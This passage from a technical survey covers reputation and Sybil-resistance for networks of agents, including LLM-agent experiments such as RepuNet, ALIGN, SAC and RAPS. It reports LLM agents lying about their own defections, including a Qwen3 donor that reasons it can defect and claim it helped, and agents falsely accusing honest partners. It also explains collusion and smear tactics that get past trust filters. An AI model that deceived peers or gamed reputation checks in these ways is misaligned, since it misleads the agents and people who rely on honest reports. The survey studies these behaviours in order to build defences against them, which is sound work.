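C is the table of trust shares, and Cᵀt adds up the trust each peer receives, weighted by the current scores of the peers that give it. The list p divides one unit among a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's founders, and is zero for everyone else. The constant a, between 0 and 1, sets the share of the total that goes directly to those peers in each round. The list p also sets the trust shares of any peer that trusts nobody. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

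Kamvar and colleagues also describe the process as a random walk. At each step, a visitor jumps to a pre-trusted peer with probability a, and otherwise chooses the next peer according to the current peer's trust shares. A peer's score is the share of time the visitor spends there.

An example with four agents shows why the jumps matter. A and B are honest, while C and D collude and trust only each other. B trusts only A. C once did a good job for A, so A places 0.75 of its trust in B and 0.25 in C. A is the only pre-trusted agent, and all four start with a score of 0.25.

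| Agent | a = 0, after 2 rounds | a = 0, after 10 rounds | a = 0, final | a = 0.2, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest, pre-trusted) | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.38 |
| B (honest) | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.23 |
| C (colluder) | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| D (colluder) | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

With a = 0, a quarter of A's score passes to C in every round and none of it comes back, so the colluders end up with all the trust in the group from one good job. With a = 0.2, a fifth of all trust returns to A in each round, and the colluders' share settles at 38%. A closed ring like this ends up with 1/a times the trust that enters it per round, which here is 5 × 0.077.

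If A had never dealt with C, the colluders would have ended with nothing at a = 0.2, but at a = 0 they would have kept the half they started with. The choice of p matters even more. If C were the pre-trusted agent instead of A, the colluders would hold all the trust at a = 0.2 as well. Kamvar and colleagues stress that no pre-trusted peer may belong to a malicious group, and suggest choosing very few pre-trusted peers. EigenTrust therefore also depends on an authority to choose p.

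Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network with 60 ordinary good peers, three pre-trusted peers, and colluders who made up 40% of the network. When peers chose sources at random, about 87% of downloads were fake. EigenTrust reduced this to about 10%, and honest users' mistakes alone would have produced 5%. These runs assumed that the network computes the scores correctly. In the full design, other peers compute each peer's score and settle disagreements by majority vote. Kamvar and colleagues warn that a malicious group with more than 40% of the network could influence the result.

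The attackers did better when they earned some trust. In a network with 20 colluders and 53 good peers, colluders that supplied good files half the time made 28% of downloads fake. Attackers needed fewer good uploads when they divided the work, with some supplying only good files and passing the trust they earned to partners that supplied only fake ones. They uploaded about 400 good files to get 5,000 fake downloads, while colluders that each mixed good and fake files needed more than 1,000 good uploads. This attack exploits EigenTrust's assumption that a peer with good files also gives honest ratings. An LLM agent that works well but recommends dishonest partners would exploit the same assumption.

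Newcomers start with a score of zero in EigenTrust, so Kamvar and colleagues have each download go to a zero-score peer with 10% probability. An attacker can create thousands of identities and discard each one after using it to send a fake file. These identities would capture most of that 10%, leaving honest newcomers almost no chance to build a record. The suggested remedy is to make it harder to join, for example by requiring a captcha, a puzzle that people can solve and computers can't. In a market for LLM agents, a captcha that worked would also keep out honest agents.

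### Why a better formula is not enough

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof, apart from trivial ones such as giving everyone the same score. A function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, so that renaming the agents changes nothing. It is Sybil-proof if no agent can improve the standing of its best-placed identity by creating extra identities. Counting good ratings is symmetric, and so is PageRank, the method for ranking web pages that EigenTrust resembles, if its random jumps are equally likely to land on any page.

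The proof works by copying the graph. If seller X ranks below seller J in a market, X can create one new identity for every agent and have these identities rate each other exactly as the real agents do. J's copy then has the same pattern of ratings around it as J, so a symmetric function must give both the same score. X controls the copy, so it has matched J's score without improving its service.

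Copying a market of 1,000 agents takes 1,000 names and all the ratings between them. That is cheap if names and ratings are free, but expensive if every rating requires a real purchase. The theorem shows that an attack exists, regardless of its cost. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, conclude that this is why defences in open systems cap the harm rather than eliminate it.

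Many formulas can be gamed with much smaller attacks. In the four-agent example, D could be a second identity of C. At a = 0.2, C scores 0.21 with D's help, compared with at most 0.11 without it, which C would get by placing its trust in A. EigenTrust is not symmetric, because it gives pre-trusted peers a special role, but it is still not Sybil-proof.

Some other asymmetric functions resist a copied market. They compute reputation from one evaluator's viewpoint, and no trust leads from the evaluator into the copy. Traupman, a computer scientist at Berkeley, points to a scheme by Feldman and colleagues based on maximum flow. It treats each agent's trust in another as a pipe with a limited capacity, and a seller's score is the most that can flow to it from the evaluator. If the evaluator trusts A up to 10 and A trusts X up to 2, at most 2 can reach X. X can create 100 identities that trust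 each other up to 1,000, but none of them can score above 2, because any trust that reaches them must pass through the pipe from A to X. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to flows of payments.

This guarantee covers each identity separately, so all 100 of X's identities could score 2, giving X a total of 200 votes if scores were used as voting weights. Maximum flow therefore suits a buyer choosing one supplier better than a group weighting votes. X can also hurt a rival by withdrawing its trust if the rival's only connection to the evaluator runs through X. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes a minimal set of requirements for resisting the most profitable Sybil attacks in networks where peers do work for one another.

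An evaluator also needs someone to trust to start with. A buyer's agent with no history has no trust links, so every seller scores zero. Even for a buyer with a network, an honest seller outside it scores the same as a fraud. A public registry could publish scores from the viewpoint of a few agents it has chosen, but it would then act as the authority. Prost adds that defences based on the trust network assume few links between honest members and false identities, and that attacks on weakly connected members at the edge of the network can defeat these defences. False identities may get links easily if honest LLM agents endorse any partner that completes a small task.

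### Making identities costly

The remaining option is to make each extra identity harder or more expensive to obtain. Methods for doing this differ in what they assume and which honest participants they exclude.

| Requirement | What it assumes | Honest participants it keeps out | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit, lost after misconduct | A trusted judge of misconduct | Owners without spare money | Forfeit it when a betrayal pays more |
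| Verified person | An issuer that gives each person only one credential | People who lack accepted documents or need anonymity | Buy or rent other people's credentials |
| Attested owner | A reliable link from each agent to a responsible person or firm | Owners who cannot or will not be named | Set up several firms |
| Waiting period | Attackers that cannot plan ahead | Agents created for one urgent task | Prepare many names in advance |

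A deposit is better than an entry fee in one respect, because honest participants eventually get their money back. But Friedman and Resnick note that a fee needs no authority to rule on misconduct. With a deposit, the victim of a successful false accusation would lose money as well as reputation.

Setting the price is difficult in both cases. In Friedman and Resnick's game with α = 0.1, an honest participant expects to earn 10 in total before leaving, so a fee above 10 keeps out anyone who values money and earnings in the game equally. They also consider a wealthy participant who values money only a hundredth as much. A fee of 10 costs this participant the equivalent of 0.1, while cheating once brings in an extra 1. Any fee the poorer participants can afford is therefore too low to deter the wealthy one from cheating.

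Verifying people avoids this problem because a person cannot buy a second identity from the issuer. Friedman and Resnick show how to do this without revealing who anyone is. A participant creates a new cryptographic key, disguises it mathematically, and sends it to an intermediary with a request signed under its real name. The intermediary checks that this person has not asked before, then signs the disguised key without learning what it is. The participant removes the disguise, and the signature remains valid. Other members can see that the holder has only one such certificate, but not who the holder is. The participant should wait a while before using the key, because the timing may otherwise reveal its identity.

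With these certificates, newcomers no longer have to accept worse treatment than established members, because nobody can return under a second certified name. But the intermediary must already have a reliable way to tell people apart. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, and notes that Douceur offers no method for ensuring each participant gets just one certificate.

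Ramji and colleagues note that identity standards designed for humans suit autonomous agents poorly. One person may have good reasons to run 20 agents. A limit of one agent per person would forbid this, but certifying each agent separately would give that person 20 votes.

Attested ownership deals with this by attaching reputation to the owner. The 20 agents share one record and one vote, and renaming an agent doesn't clear the record. But the shared record can mislead, because one compromised agent damages the reputation of 19 sound ones, and an untested agent inherits a reputation that others earned. A fresh start now requires registering another firm, which is expensive for a hobbyist but cheap for an organised fraudster.

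A waiting period is easy to administer, but it has a version of the weakness that Douceur found in vouching and puzzles. An attacker can register 1,000 names today and let them all age together, so the thousandth name takes no longer than the first. The wait deters only attackers that need a replacement name immediately. Requiring newcomers to do useful work during the wait would increase the effort needed for each name, but honest newcomers would have to do the same work.

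Designers can combine these measures. MagMell, a publishing network that Prost has specified but not built, puts newcomers on probation and has existing members stake some of their own reputation when they vouch for them. Colluders can still admit each other, but they risk losing that stake if the newcomer misbehaves. The design also makes it harder for honest newcomers without contacts to get in.

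All these measures check an identity when it enters, but someone else can take control of it later. Prost lists the trade in established identities as a separate attack. Someone who buys a well-rated identity also gets its record, so other agents will keep trusting it until the new owner misbehaves.

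## Simulated societies in which LLM agents gossip and shun defectors

Theory can show the limits of what gossip and reputation can achieve, but it can't predict whether LLM agents will report honestly, believe what they hear or cut off an agent that cheats. Two research teams have tested this in small simulated societies whose members play economic games. In RepuNet, each agent keeps its own opinions of the others and gossips to one listener at a time. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* introduces ALIGN, in which whoever witnesses an act broadcasts a judgement of it to everyone in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism. Agents in both societies usually cooperated far more with the reputation system than without it, but the evidence on how they cope with lies is weaker.

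Both systems rely on indirect reciprocity, which means helping those who have helped others. Agents that may never meet again can't count on later encounters to reward or punish each other, so they need to know how a partner has treated others. They can learn this through gossip.

### RepuNet: private reputations and cut links

Ren, Fu and colleagues gave each agent in a multi-agent system (MAS) its own database of reputations (*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, 2025; presented at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, in May 2026). Each entry records an agent's identity, the scenario, the agent's role, a description in words, and a score from −1 to 1. The scenario and role matter because an agent that is fair as an investor may not be fair when it handles someone else's money. Each agent also keeps an entry about itself, estimating how others see it,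 to encourage it to protect its reputation.

The LLM updates the score itself, without a formula. After a meeting, it receives the old entry and a record of what happened, then writes a new entry that reflects the partner's trustworthiness, helpfulness and competence. The agent also decides whether to build, keep or cut a link to that partner, where a link means it is willing to deal with the partner again.

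The agent may then gossip about the meeting to a listener of its choice. The listener rates the story on a five-point scale from "very uncredible" to "very credible", based on the gossiper's reputation and on how much earlier gossip the listener found hard to believe. The listener then updates its entry for the agent being discussed and may cut its link to that agent, but it cannot form a new link based on gossip alone.

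Ren and colleagues tested the system with 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. Prompts described ten of them as self-interested and ten as altruistic, and all 20 started without links. They faced three scenarios:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. They earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing.
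- In voluntary participation, agents decide whether to join a programme that reduces their energy use. Everyone benefits from lower demand, but only participants bear the inconvenience. Agents talk in pairs and can change their decision every five rounds.
- In trading investment, a trustee proposes how to share the proceeds of an investment. If the investor accepts, its money doubles, and the trustee either shares it as agreed or breaks the agreement.

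The table gives average cooperation rates over the last five rounds of five runs. It includes ablations, which are runs with one part of the system removed.

| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Voluntary participation | Trading investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

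Most of the increase in cooperation came from reputation. Adding gossip raised cooperation by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Cooperation rose in all three scenarios, but each figure has a margin of 1 to 4 points, so the gain from gossip could be due to chance. One likely reason the gain was small is that 20 agents that keep meeting each other soon learn most of what they need first-hand. Gossip should matter more in a large market, where most partners are strangers, but RepuNet's experiments did not include one.

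Ren and colleagues write that cooperation fell below 20% without the reputation mechanism. Their figures support this only for runs where they also removed gossip.

The rates also suggest that RepuNet worked mainly by deterrence. If all 20 agents made equally many choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the ten altruists could account for at most 50 points of the 93% cooperation rate, so the self-interested agents must have cooperated in at least 86% of their choices. By the same reasoning, the altruists cooperated in at most 18% of their choices when there was no reputation system. An agent's behaviour depended much more on whether others tracked its reputation than on the character described in its prompt.

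The evidence that agents isolated defectors is weaker. Network snapshots from one of the five runs show agents with high reputations forming dense clusters, with low-reputation defectors left outside. Across all five runs, agents that cooperated more had higher reputations, so the scores tracked behaviour, but this doesn't show how often agents cut off the right partner.

The main result holds for more than one model. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, RepuNet raised cooperation from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

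### Praise and complaints

Ren and colleagues also ran a sentiment classifier on the gossip from the voluntary participation scenario. It rated about 90% of the gossip as positive, and the agents that others talked about most had the highest reputations. The researchers contrast this with human gossip and conclude that LLM agents prefer sharing praise.

This may overstate the bias. About 85% of agents were taking part in the programme by the end, so even impartial gossips would have had mostly good behaviour to report. A better measure is how often an agent complains after seeing bad behaviour.

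*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* provides figures closer to this. In its version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that had just seen a partner defect used a mocking, complaining or critical tone in about 40% of their messages (42.6% for the models that the paper classes as reasoning models and 38.2% for chat models). The other messages were neutral or praising. These figures suggest that agents often respond mildly to being cheated, but they don't measure how often agents concealed a defection, because a neutral message can still report one accurately.

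When victims are reluctant to complain, the group takes longer to contain a cheat. If 40% of victims complain and the group acts after two complaints, a cheat can exploit five victims on average before the group responds, compared with two if every victim complained. Ballot stuffing is also harder to notice in a channel full of praise, because false praise looks like the rest.

Designers can reduce the problem by requiring a report after every interaction, as ALIGN does. RepuNet lets agents decide whether to say anything, so a listener can't tell whether nothing happened or the witness didn't want to complain. Asking agents for facts separately from tone would also help, since a polite description of a missed delivery is still evidence.

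### Why gossip can sustain cooperation

ALIGN's main test is the donation game. In each meeting, a donor decides whether to pay a cost c so that a recipient gains a larger benefit b. The donor becomes the recipient in its next meeting, and no two agents meet twice. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* looks for subgame-perfect equilibria, which are sets of strategies where no agent could gain by changing its own strategy at any point in the game while the others keep theirs.

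Suppose first that only the recipient sees what the donor does (private monitoring). Let V be the donor's expected future income. The donor's choice cannot affect V, because the recipient will never meet it again and nobody else knows. Helping is worth −c + γV and defecting is worth γV, so defecting is always better by c. The only equilibrium is for everyone to defect every time.

Now suppose that the game has no fixed end and each recipient truthfully announces what the donor did. Agents help anyone with a clean record and refuse anyone reported for defecting. A donor that keeps helping pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c in the one after, and so on:

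−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²)

A donor that defects pays nothing now but receives nothing later, for a total of 0. Helping is therefore at least as good whenever γb ≥ c, or

γ ≥ c / b

The experiments use c = 1 and b = 5, so the threshold is 0.2. Continued cooperation is worth about 198 at γ = 0.99 but about −0.5 at γ = 0.1, where defecting is better.

A known final round would remove this incentive even if everyone could see everything. Nobody has a reason to help in the last round, so nobody can expect a reward for helping in the round before it, and the same argument applies to every earlier round.

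Even without a final round, gossip does not guarantee cooperation. If all the other donors defect regardless of the gossip, an agent that helps loses c and gains nothing, so universal defection is also an equilibrium. Defection can also take hold if recipients send untruthful messages. The mathematics can't determine which outcome a group of LLM agents will reach.

Recipients also have little reason to tell the truth. An agent's future income depends on what others report about it, not on what it reports about them, so it loses nothing by either honesty or lying. A small bribe from the donor, or a small benefit from a rival's exclusion, would make lying worthwhile. Ye and Steinhardt's marketing agents did stand to benefit from a rival's exclusion.

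A further difficulty, which the paper's proof does not address, arises when an honest donor refuses to help a known cheat. If this is truthfully reported as a defection, other agents that follow the simple rule will refuse to help the donor. With a high discount factor, the donor would do better to keep helping the cheat, and shunning would collapse. Agents can avoid this by excusing a refusal when the recipient already had a bad record. But they then need to know the recipient's record as well as the donor's, and one false accusation can excuse refusing to help an honest agent.

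### What eight models did

The experiments had nine agents and 36 rounds, just enough for each pair to meet once. The prompts described the agents as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and the game as continuing indefinitely. They included no instruction to cooperate, but did mention that public messages might affect how others later treated an agent.

The table shows the share of donors that helped, averaged over five runs at γ = 0.99. In the third column, recipients could send only a 1 for good behaviour or a 0 for bad. In the last column, recipients gossiped freely, and donors could also publish their own account of what they had done.

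| Model | No gossip | ALIGN gossip | Only 1 or 0 | Donors also report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 100% | 73% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 47% | 71% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 81% | 15% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 56% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 36% | 0% |
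| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 99% | 94% |

Gossip increased cooperation for every model, in most cases from zero. No agent met the same partner twice, so gossip was the only source of reputation, unlike in RepuNet. The results were less consistent in ALIGN's five-agent Prisoner's Dilemma, where the cooperation rate with gossip ranged from 17% for LLaMA 4 Maverick to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner.

Some models responded to incentives much as the theory predicts. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner always defected at γ = 0.1, helped 80% of the time at γ = 0.5, and always helped at γ = 0.99. But GPT-4o Mini helped every time at γ = 0.1, when helping brought no net benefit, and 96% of the time in a gossip game with a known last round. A high cooperation rate from a model like this is poor evidence that the reputation system is working.

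*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* concludes that stronger reasoning leads to cooperation that follows incentives more closely. The results for DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini fit this conclusion. But Kimi-K2-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which the paper also classes as reasoning models, cooperated less than three of the four chat models when agents could gossip. Both stopped cooperating altogether when the experimenters removed the step in which agents reflect on past rounds.

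Replacing written gossip with a 1 or 0 barely changed cooperation in four models and reduced it in the other four. When the agents weren't told what the numbers meant, o4-mini's cooperation dropped to 20%. Written gossip therefore helps partly because the models already understand praise and blame from their training. The paper acknowledges that their cooperation may depend on such human-like assumptions about reputation.

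In a simulated market, six sellers choose between high and low quality, and six buyers choose an expensive customised product, a cheap standard one, or no purchase. With DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, public reviews raised the share of high-quality products from 11% to 99%, and customised purchases from 8% to 95%. With Kimi-K2-Instruct, sellers' good behaviour did not automatically lead to trust. The share of high-quality products also reached 99%, but buyers chose the customised version only 38% of the time, even though it would have benefited both sides.

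Cooperation rates vary widely with the setup. Without any reputation system, GPT-4o mini cooperated in 9% of choices in RepuNet's Prisoner's Dilemma, even though half of the agents had altruistic descriptions, and in 91% of choices in ALIGN's open-ended version. The payoffs, prompts and number of rounds all differed between the studies, so comparisons within each study are more informative than the rates themselves.

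### Persistent defectors, liars and colluders

RepuNet did not test lying gossipers. Its listeners rate how credible a story is, but no agent was told to lie, and none of the ablations removed the credibility rating on its own. The rating also gives more weight to gossipers with good reputations, which relies on an assumption similar to the one attackers exploited in EigenTrust.

ALIGN did include hostile agents. In one test, a "greedy" agent always defected and sent no messages. The others helped it less often as it had more meetings and criticism of it spread. The paper plots this decline but doesn't state its size. This was an easy case because the greedy agent never behaved well or disputed what others said about it.

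A second test included two colluders that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised the regular agents. With most models, the regular agents earned more on average than the colluders. The paper again plots the differences without giving numbers, so it is hard to judge how much protection the system provides.

Agents can detect some of these lies even though no pair meets twice. An agent can't use its own experience to check a report about a stranger, but it can sometimes use it to judge the reporter. If A helps B and B announces that A defected, A learns that B lies and can discount B's praise for C. Other agents can't do the same, because the recipient is the only witness to each donation. They can only weigh B's report against A's record, and waiting won't bring a second confirmation.

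The colluders were easier to detect because they defected against everyone, which gave each donor they mistreated a reason to distrust them. Colluders that helped all their partners and lied about only one rival would leave far less evidence. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* also used only two colluders and does not report how the result changes with more.

Letting donors report on themselves was more damaging for some models. Donors running on LLaMA 4 Maverick helped in only 15% of meetings, down from 94%, and only 15% of their reports were truthful. Kimi-K2-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-Instruct also cooperated much less and often lied about it. In one case, a Qwen3 donor reasoned that it could defect in the first round and claim to have helped, because later agents would be unsure which account to believe. These donors and everyone else in the group earned less in the long run. The paper accurately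 describes ALIGN as robust to deceptive self-reports for most models, but three of the eight were clear exceptions.

### When an honest agent gets shunned

Agents also made false reports without being told to. One Qwen3 agent received help from a donor called Jack, then announced that Jack had defected and urged others not to cooperate with him. A Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had defected, which could protect the donor from punishment.

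Rare errors can exclude many honest agents if the group never forgets a bad report. Suppose 2% of reports wrongly describe help as defection, and agents shun anyone with a single bad report. An honest agent in the nine-agent game acts as donor four times, so it has about an 8% chance of receiving at least one false report. After 50 donations, that chance would be 64%. ALIGN lets its agents judge for themselves instead of requiring such a strict rule, but its games are too short to show how errors build up.

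The published measures also barely capture wrongful exclusion. Cooperation rates and average earnings can stay high while one honest agent receives nothing. In a group of nine that otherwise cooperates fully, refusing all help to one honest agent would lower the cooperation rate by only a ninth. A better test would measure how many honest agents the group shuns, how many meetings pass before it accepts them again, and how much they lose in the meantime.

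Neither ALIGN nor RepuNet makes it easy for an agent to recover from a bad reputation. ALIGN keeps every message permanently. In RepuNet, favourable gossip can persuade a listener to keep a link but cannot restore one that the listener has cut, so the excluded agent needs another direct meeting to regain it. The self-report results show that some models would lie if allowed to answer an accusation, even though allowing a reply seems fair. Independent evidence, such as a payment record or delivery log, would be more useful than another statement from either side. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* itself calls for safeguards against false gossip and unfair exclusion. The danger is greater when a system removes several agents at once, as in GroupGuard's study of group exclusion.

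### From games to working agents

These experiments show that LLM agents can use reputation to sustain cooperation when conditions are favourable. In the donation game, the recipient knows for certain whether the donor helped. Deployed agents often have to judge whether a peer behaved badly, so their gossip would be much noisier. Both studies also fix the agents' identities, which makes exclusion a stronger threat than it would be in a market where agents can escape a bad reputation by taking a new identity.

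The populations have only 5 to 20 agents, and ALIGN's agents read the whole public log before they act. If 1,000 agents each received ten messages of 100 words, the log would contain a million words. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* suggests storing messages outside the prompt and retrieving only those about the current partner. This would keep prompts short but hide what the same gossipers had said about everyone else. An agent that had caught a gossiper lying about it would need to remember that the gossiper had lied, and an agent that had never dealt with that gossiper would have even less basis for doubting its messages.

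## Experiments that score and down-weight agents in a working group

When agents solve problems or write code together, someone has to judge an agent's work before its score can change. The systems that researchers have tested differ mainly in who judges: the agent that receives a message, that same agent with help from witnesses, a judge outside the group, or an operator who already knows the correct answers. Attackers have less control over evidence from outside the group, but many real tasks don't provide any.

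### Rating each message on its own

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* presents Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), a method that has no leader and keeps no record of past behaviour. Each agent answers the question, then uses its own model to rate the correctness of its answer and its neighbours' answers from 0 to 1. It ignores any rating the neighbours give themselves. It then drops up to F of the answers that scored lower than its own, starting with the lowest, where F is the number of unreliable neighbours the designer wants to tolerate. After reading the remaining answers, it revises its own.

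Suppose F is 3 and an agent rates its own answer 0.7 and its six neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. It drops the three lowest-rated answers and reads the other three. If all six had scored above 0.7, it would have dropped none. The network has to be dense enough that every agent still has at least one neighbour left after dropping F of them.

The main tests used seven agents and six rounds of discussion. Four honest agents ran on a strong model and two on a weaker one. The attacker replayed stored answers from a weak model and claimed complete confidence in them. The tests used 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. With SAC, most of the honest agents ended with the correct answer on 73–75% of the problems, compared with 47–50% with CP-WBFT, an earlier method that relies on the confidence agents report in their own answers. The weaker honest agents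 also learned from the stronger ones under SAC, and their accuracy rose from about 43% to 55–60%.

The comparison favours SAC because false confidence is an attack on CP-WBFT that SAC ignores by design. It is good evidence against trusting self-reported confidence but weaker evidence that SAC can stop a persuasive lie. The filter lets a wrong answer through if it is convincing enough to score higher than the agent's own. The paper warns that an agent that is overconfident in a wrong answer may also drop its neighbours' correct ones, but it does not report how often this happened.

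Discussion could still make the best agents less accurate. In a test with four honest agents on GPT-5.6 Sol and three attackers, the honest agents solved every problem from the HMMT-25 mathematics competition before discussion. Afterwards, they solved 93% with SAC and 10% with CP-WBFT. SAC also requires 91 model calls for seven agents to complete six rounds, compared with seven calls if each agent answers once.

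SAC has no memory of earlier questions, so an attacker gains nothing from having behaved well on them. But it also starts each question by treating an agent that has lied repeatedly the same as one that has never lied.

### A watchdog with a memory

RAPS, the method in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, adds that memory by adapting the reputation system that Buchegger and Le Boudec designed for radio networks. When agent A passes work to agent B, A's "watchdog", an LLM call, checks B's output. It records 0 if the output is useful and consistent, and 1 if it finds a problem such as a factual error or tool misuse.

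A keeps three ratings of B: one for the quality of B's work as A has seen it, one for B's reliability as a witness, and an overall reputation that combines A's evidence with testimony from others. Each rating is a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability with two counts. Here x counts bad behaviour and y counts good behaviour. Both start at 1, and each new record s changes them as follows:

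x ← λx + s

y ← λy + (1 − s)

The forgetting factor λ was 0.9 in the experiments, so each new record reduces the weight of the older ones by a tenth. The rating is x / (x + y), the estimated probability of bad behaviour, so a low rating is good. A is more certain of the rating when the counts are larger. A sends work only to peers with an overall rating below 0.7.

A newcomer's rating starts at 0.5. One bad output raises it to 1.9/2.8, or 0.68, and a second raises it to 0.77, which cuts the agent off. An agent with a long perfect record has a y of almost 10 and an x of almost 0, so it takes 12 bad outputs in a row to push its rating above the 0.7 cutoff. Without forgetting, an agent with 100 good outputs would be cut off only at its 235th bad output in a row. Forgetting therefore limits how far an attacker can exploit a good record, but an established agent still gets much more leeway than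 a new one.

### How the deviation test treats a smear and a true warning

Two bad outputs from a newcomer are enough for one observer, but every other agent would have to learn the same lesson for itself. RAPS therefore lets A ask other agents for their own counts on B. To guard against lies, A compares each witness's rating with its current overall rating of B:

deviation = |witness's rating − A's rating| / √(witness's variance + A's variance)

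The variance of a rating is xy / ((x + y)²(x + y + 1)), which shrinks as the counts grow. If the deviation is at least δ, the testimony fails the test and A records a mark against the witness. If it passes, A adds a fraction ω of the witness's counts to its own. The published settings omit δ and ω, so the following example uses δ = 2 and ω = 0.5.

Suppose B has worked well for A, and A's counts for B are 1 bad and 7 good, which gives B a rating of 0.125. C wants to discredit B and claims counts of 7 bad and 1 good. The two ratings differ by 0.75, and each has a variance of 0.012, so the deviation is 4.8 and A rejects C's claim.

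Suppose that B really has turned malicious. D is the first agent harmed, and honestly reports the same counts of 7 and 1. The deviation is again 4.8, so A rejects a true warning and marks D as an unreliable witness. If B then starts sending A bad outputs too, D's report would pass the test only after A had received five of them, so A couldn't use the warning when it would help most. Without any help, A would cut B off after nine.

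A patient liar can also get around the test by exaggerating less, as the table shows. C makes the last two reports one after the other.

| Report about B | Bad and good counts | Deviation | Effect on A's rating of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C's crude smear | 7 and 1 | 4.8 | Rejected, stays at 0.125 |
| D's true warning | 7 and 1 | 4.8 | Rejected, stays at 0.125 |
| C's mild smear | 2 and 2 | 1.5 | Accepted, rises to 0.20 |
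| C's harsher smear afterwards | 2 and 1 | 1.8 | Accepted, rises to 0.26 |

The harsher smear would have failed if C had sent it first, with a deviation of 2.08. It passes because the mild smear has already shifted A's opinion of B. C would need to know roughly what A thinks of B, but could learn this by watching whether A gives B work.

Under RAPS, A still uses a report that fails the test if it trusts the witness. This exception would let D's warning through if D had a good record as a witness, but it would also let through a smear from a colluder that had built up the same record. The published formula for the exception appears to be reversed. It admits witnesses whose rating is above a threshold, but the rating counts each failed test as 1, so the formula would select the witnesses that had failed most often.

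### What the RAPS experiments tested

The attack experiments used 153 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. All the agents ran on the same commercial model, which the paper does not name. The researchers replaced some agents' instructions with a prompt to lie. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Liars in the group | RAPS | RAPS without reputation | Multi-agent debate |
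|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 88.2 | 86.9 | 85.0 |
| 1 of 5 | 87.6 | 83.7 | 78.4 |
| 2 of 5 | 84.3 | 69.3 | 62.1 |
| 3 of 5 | 83.0 | 33.3 | 30.7 |
| 5 of 10 | 86.3 | 53.6 | 47.7 |

With only 153 questions, chance could explain differences of a few points, but not the 50-point gap with three liars. A single agent that reasoned step by step also scored 83.0%, so the result for three liars is about what you would expect if the watchdogs removed all three and the honest agents worked undisturbed.

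RAPS can survive a lying majority because the group never votes on who is lying. Each watchdog runs on the same model as the agents, and that model can answer most MMLU questions by itself, so a watchdog can usually recognise a wrong answer. Watchdogs would protect the group much less on a task where they could not tell good work from bad.

The experiments also provide almost no evidence about gossip. The liars gave wrong answers, but the paper reports no attack in which witnesses gave false testimony. No run removed testimony while keeping the watchdogs, and the published pseudocode updates reputations only from what each agent sees for itself. The improvement may therefore come entirely from first-hand evidence, so the deviation test remains unproven for LLM agents.

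The paper does not report how often a watchdog penalised an honest agent. Reputation improved accuracy by 0.8 to 1.3 points on three benchmarks when there were no liars, so false alarms probably did little harm on these tasks. The paper acknowledges that liars can do damage early, before the watchdogs have enough evidence.

The same tests also show the danger of relying on a single controller. Puppeteer, in which a central model directs the other agents, fell from 84.3% to 13.7% when the attackers compromised that model.

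### Sharing credit for the team's answer

A judge outside the group can replace the watchdogs. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, score agents by their contributions to the team's past answers. After each question, the judge gives the team's final answer a reward between −1 and 1. The system then estimates how much each agent contributed to that answer and updates its credibility, which starts at 0.5:

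new credibility = old credibility × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

Here η sets the size of each step. An agent's credibility rises when it contributed a lot to a correct answer and falls when it contributed a lot to a wrong one.

If the agents don't talk to each other, the system can calculate their contributions as Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a joint reward. An agent's Shapley value is the average change in the reward when its answer is added, taken over every order in which the agents could have joined the team. This doesn't work when agents talk, because each one's answer depends on who else was there, so the judge estimates the contributions from the transcript instead. The agents never see these estimates, which makes the estimates harder to game.

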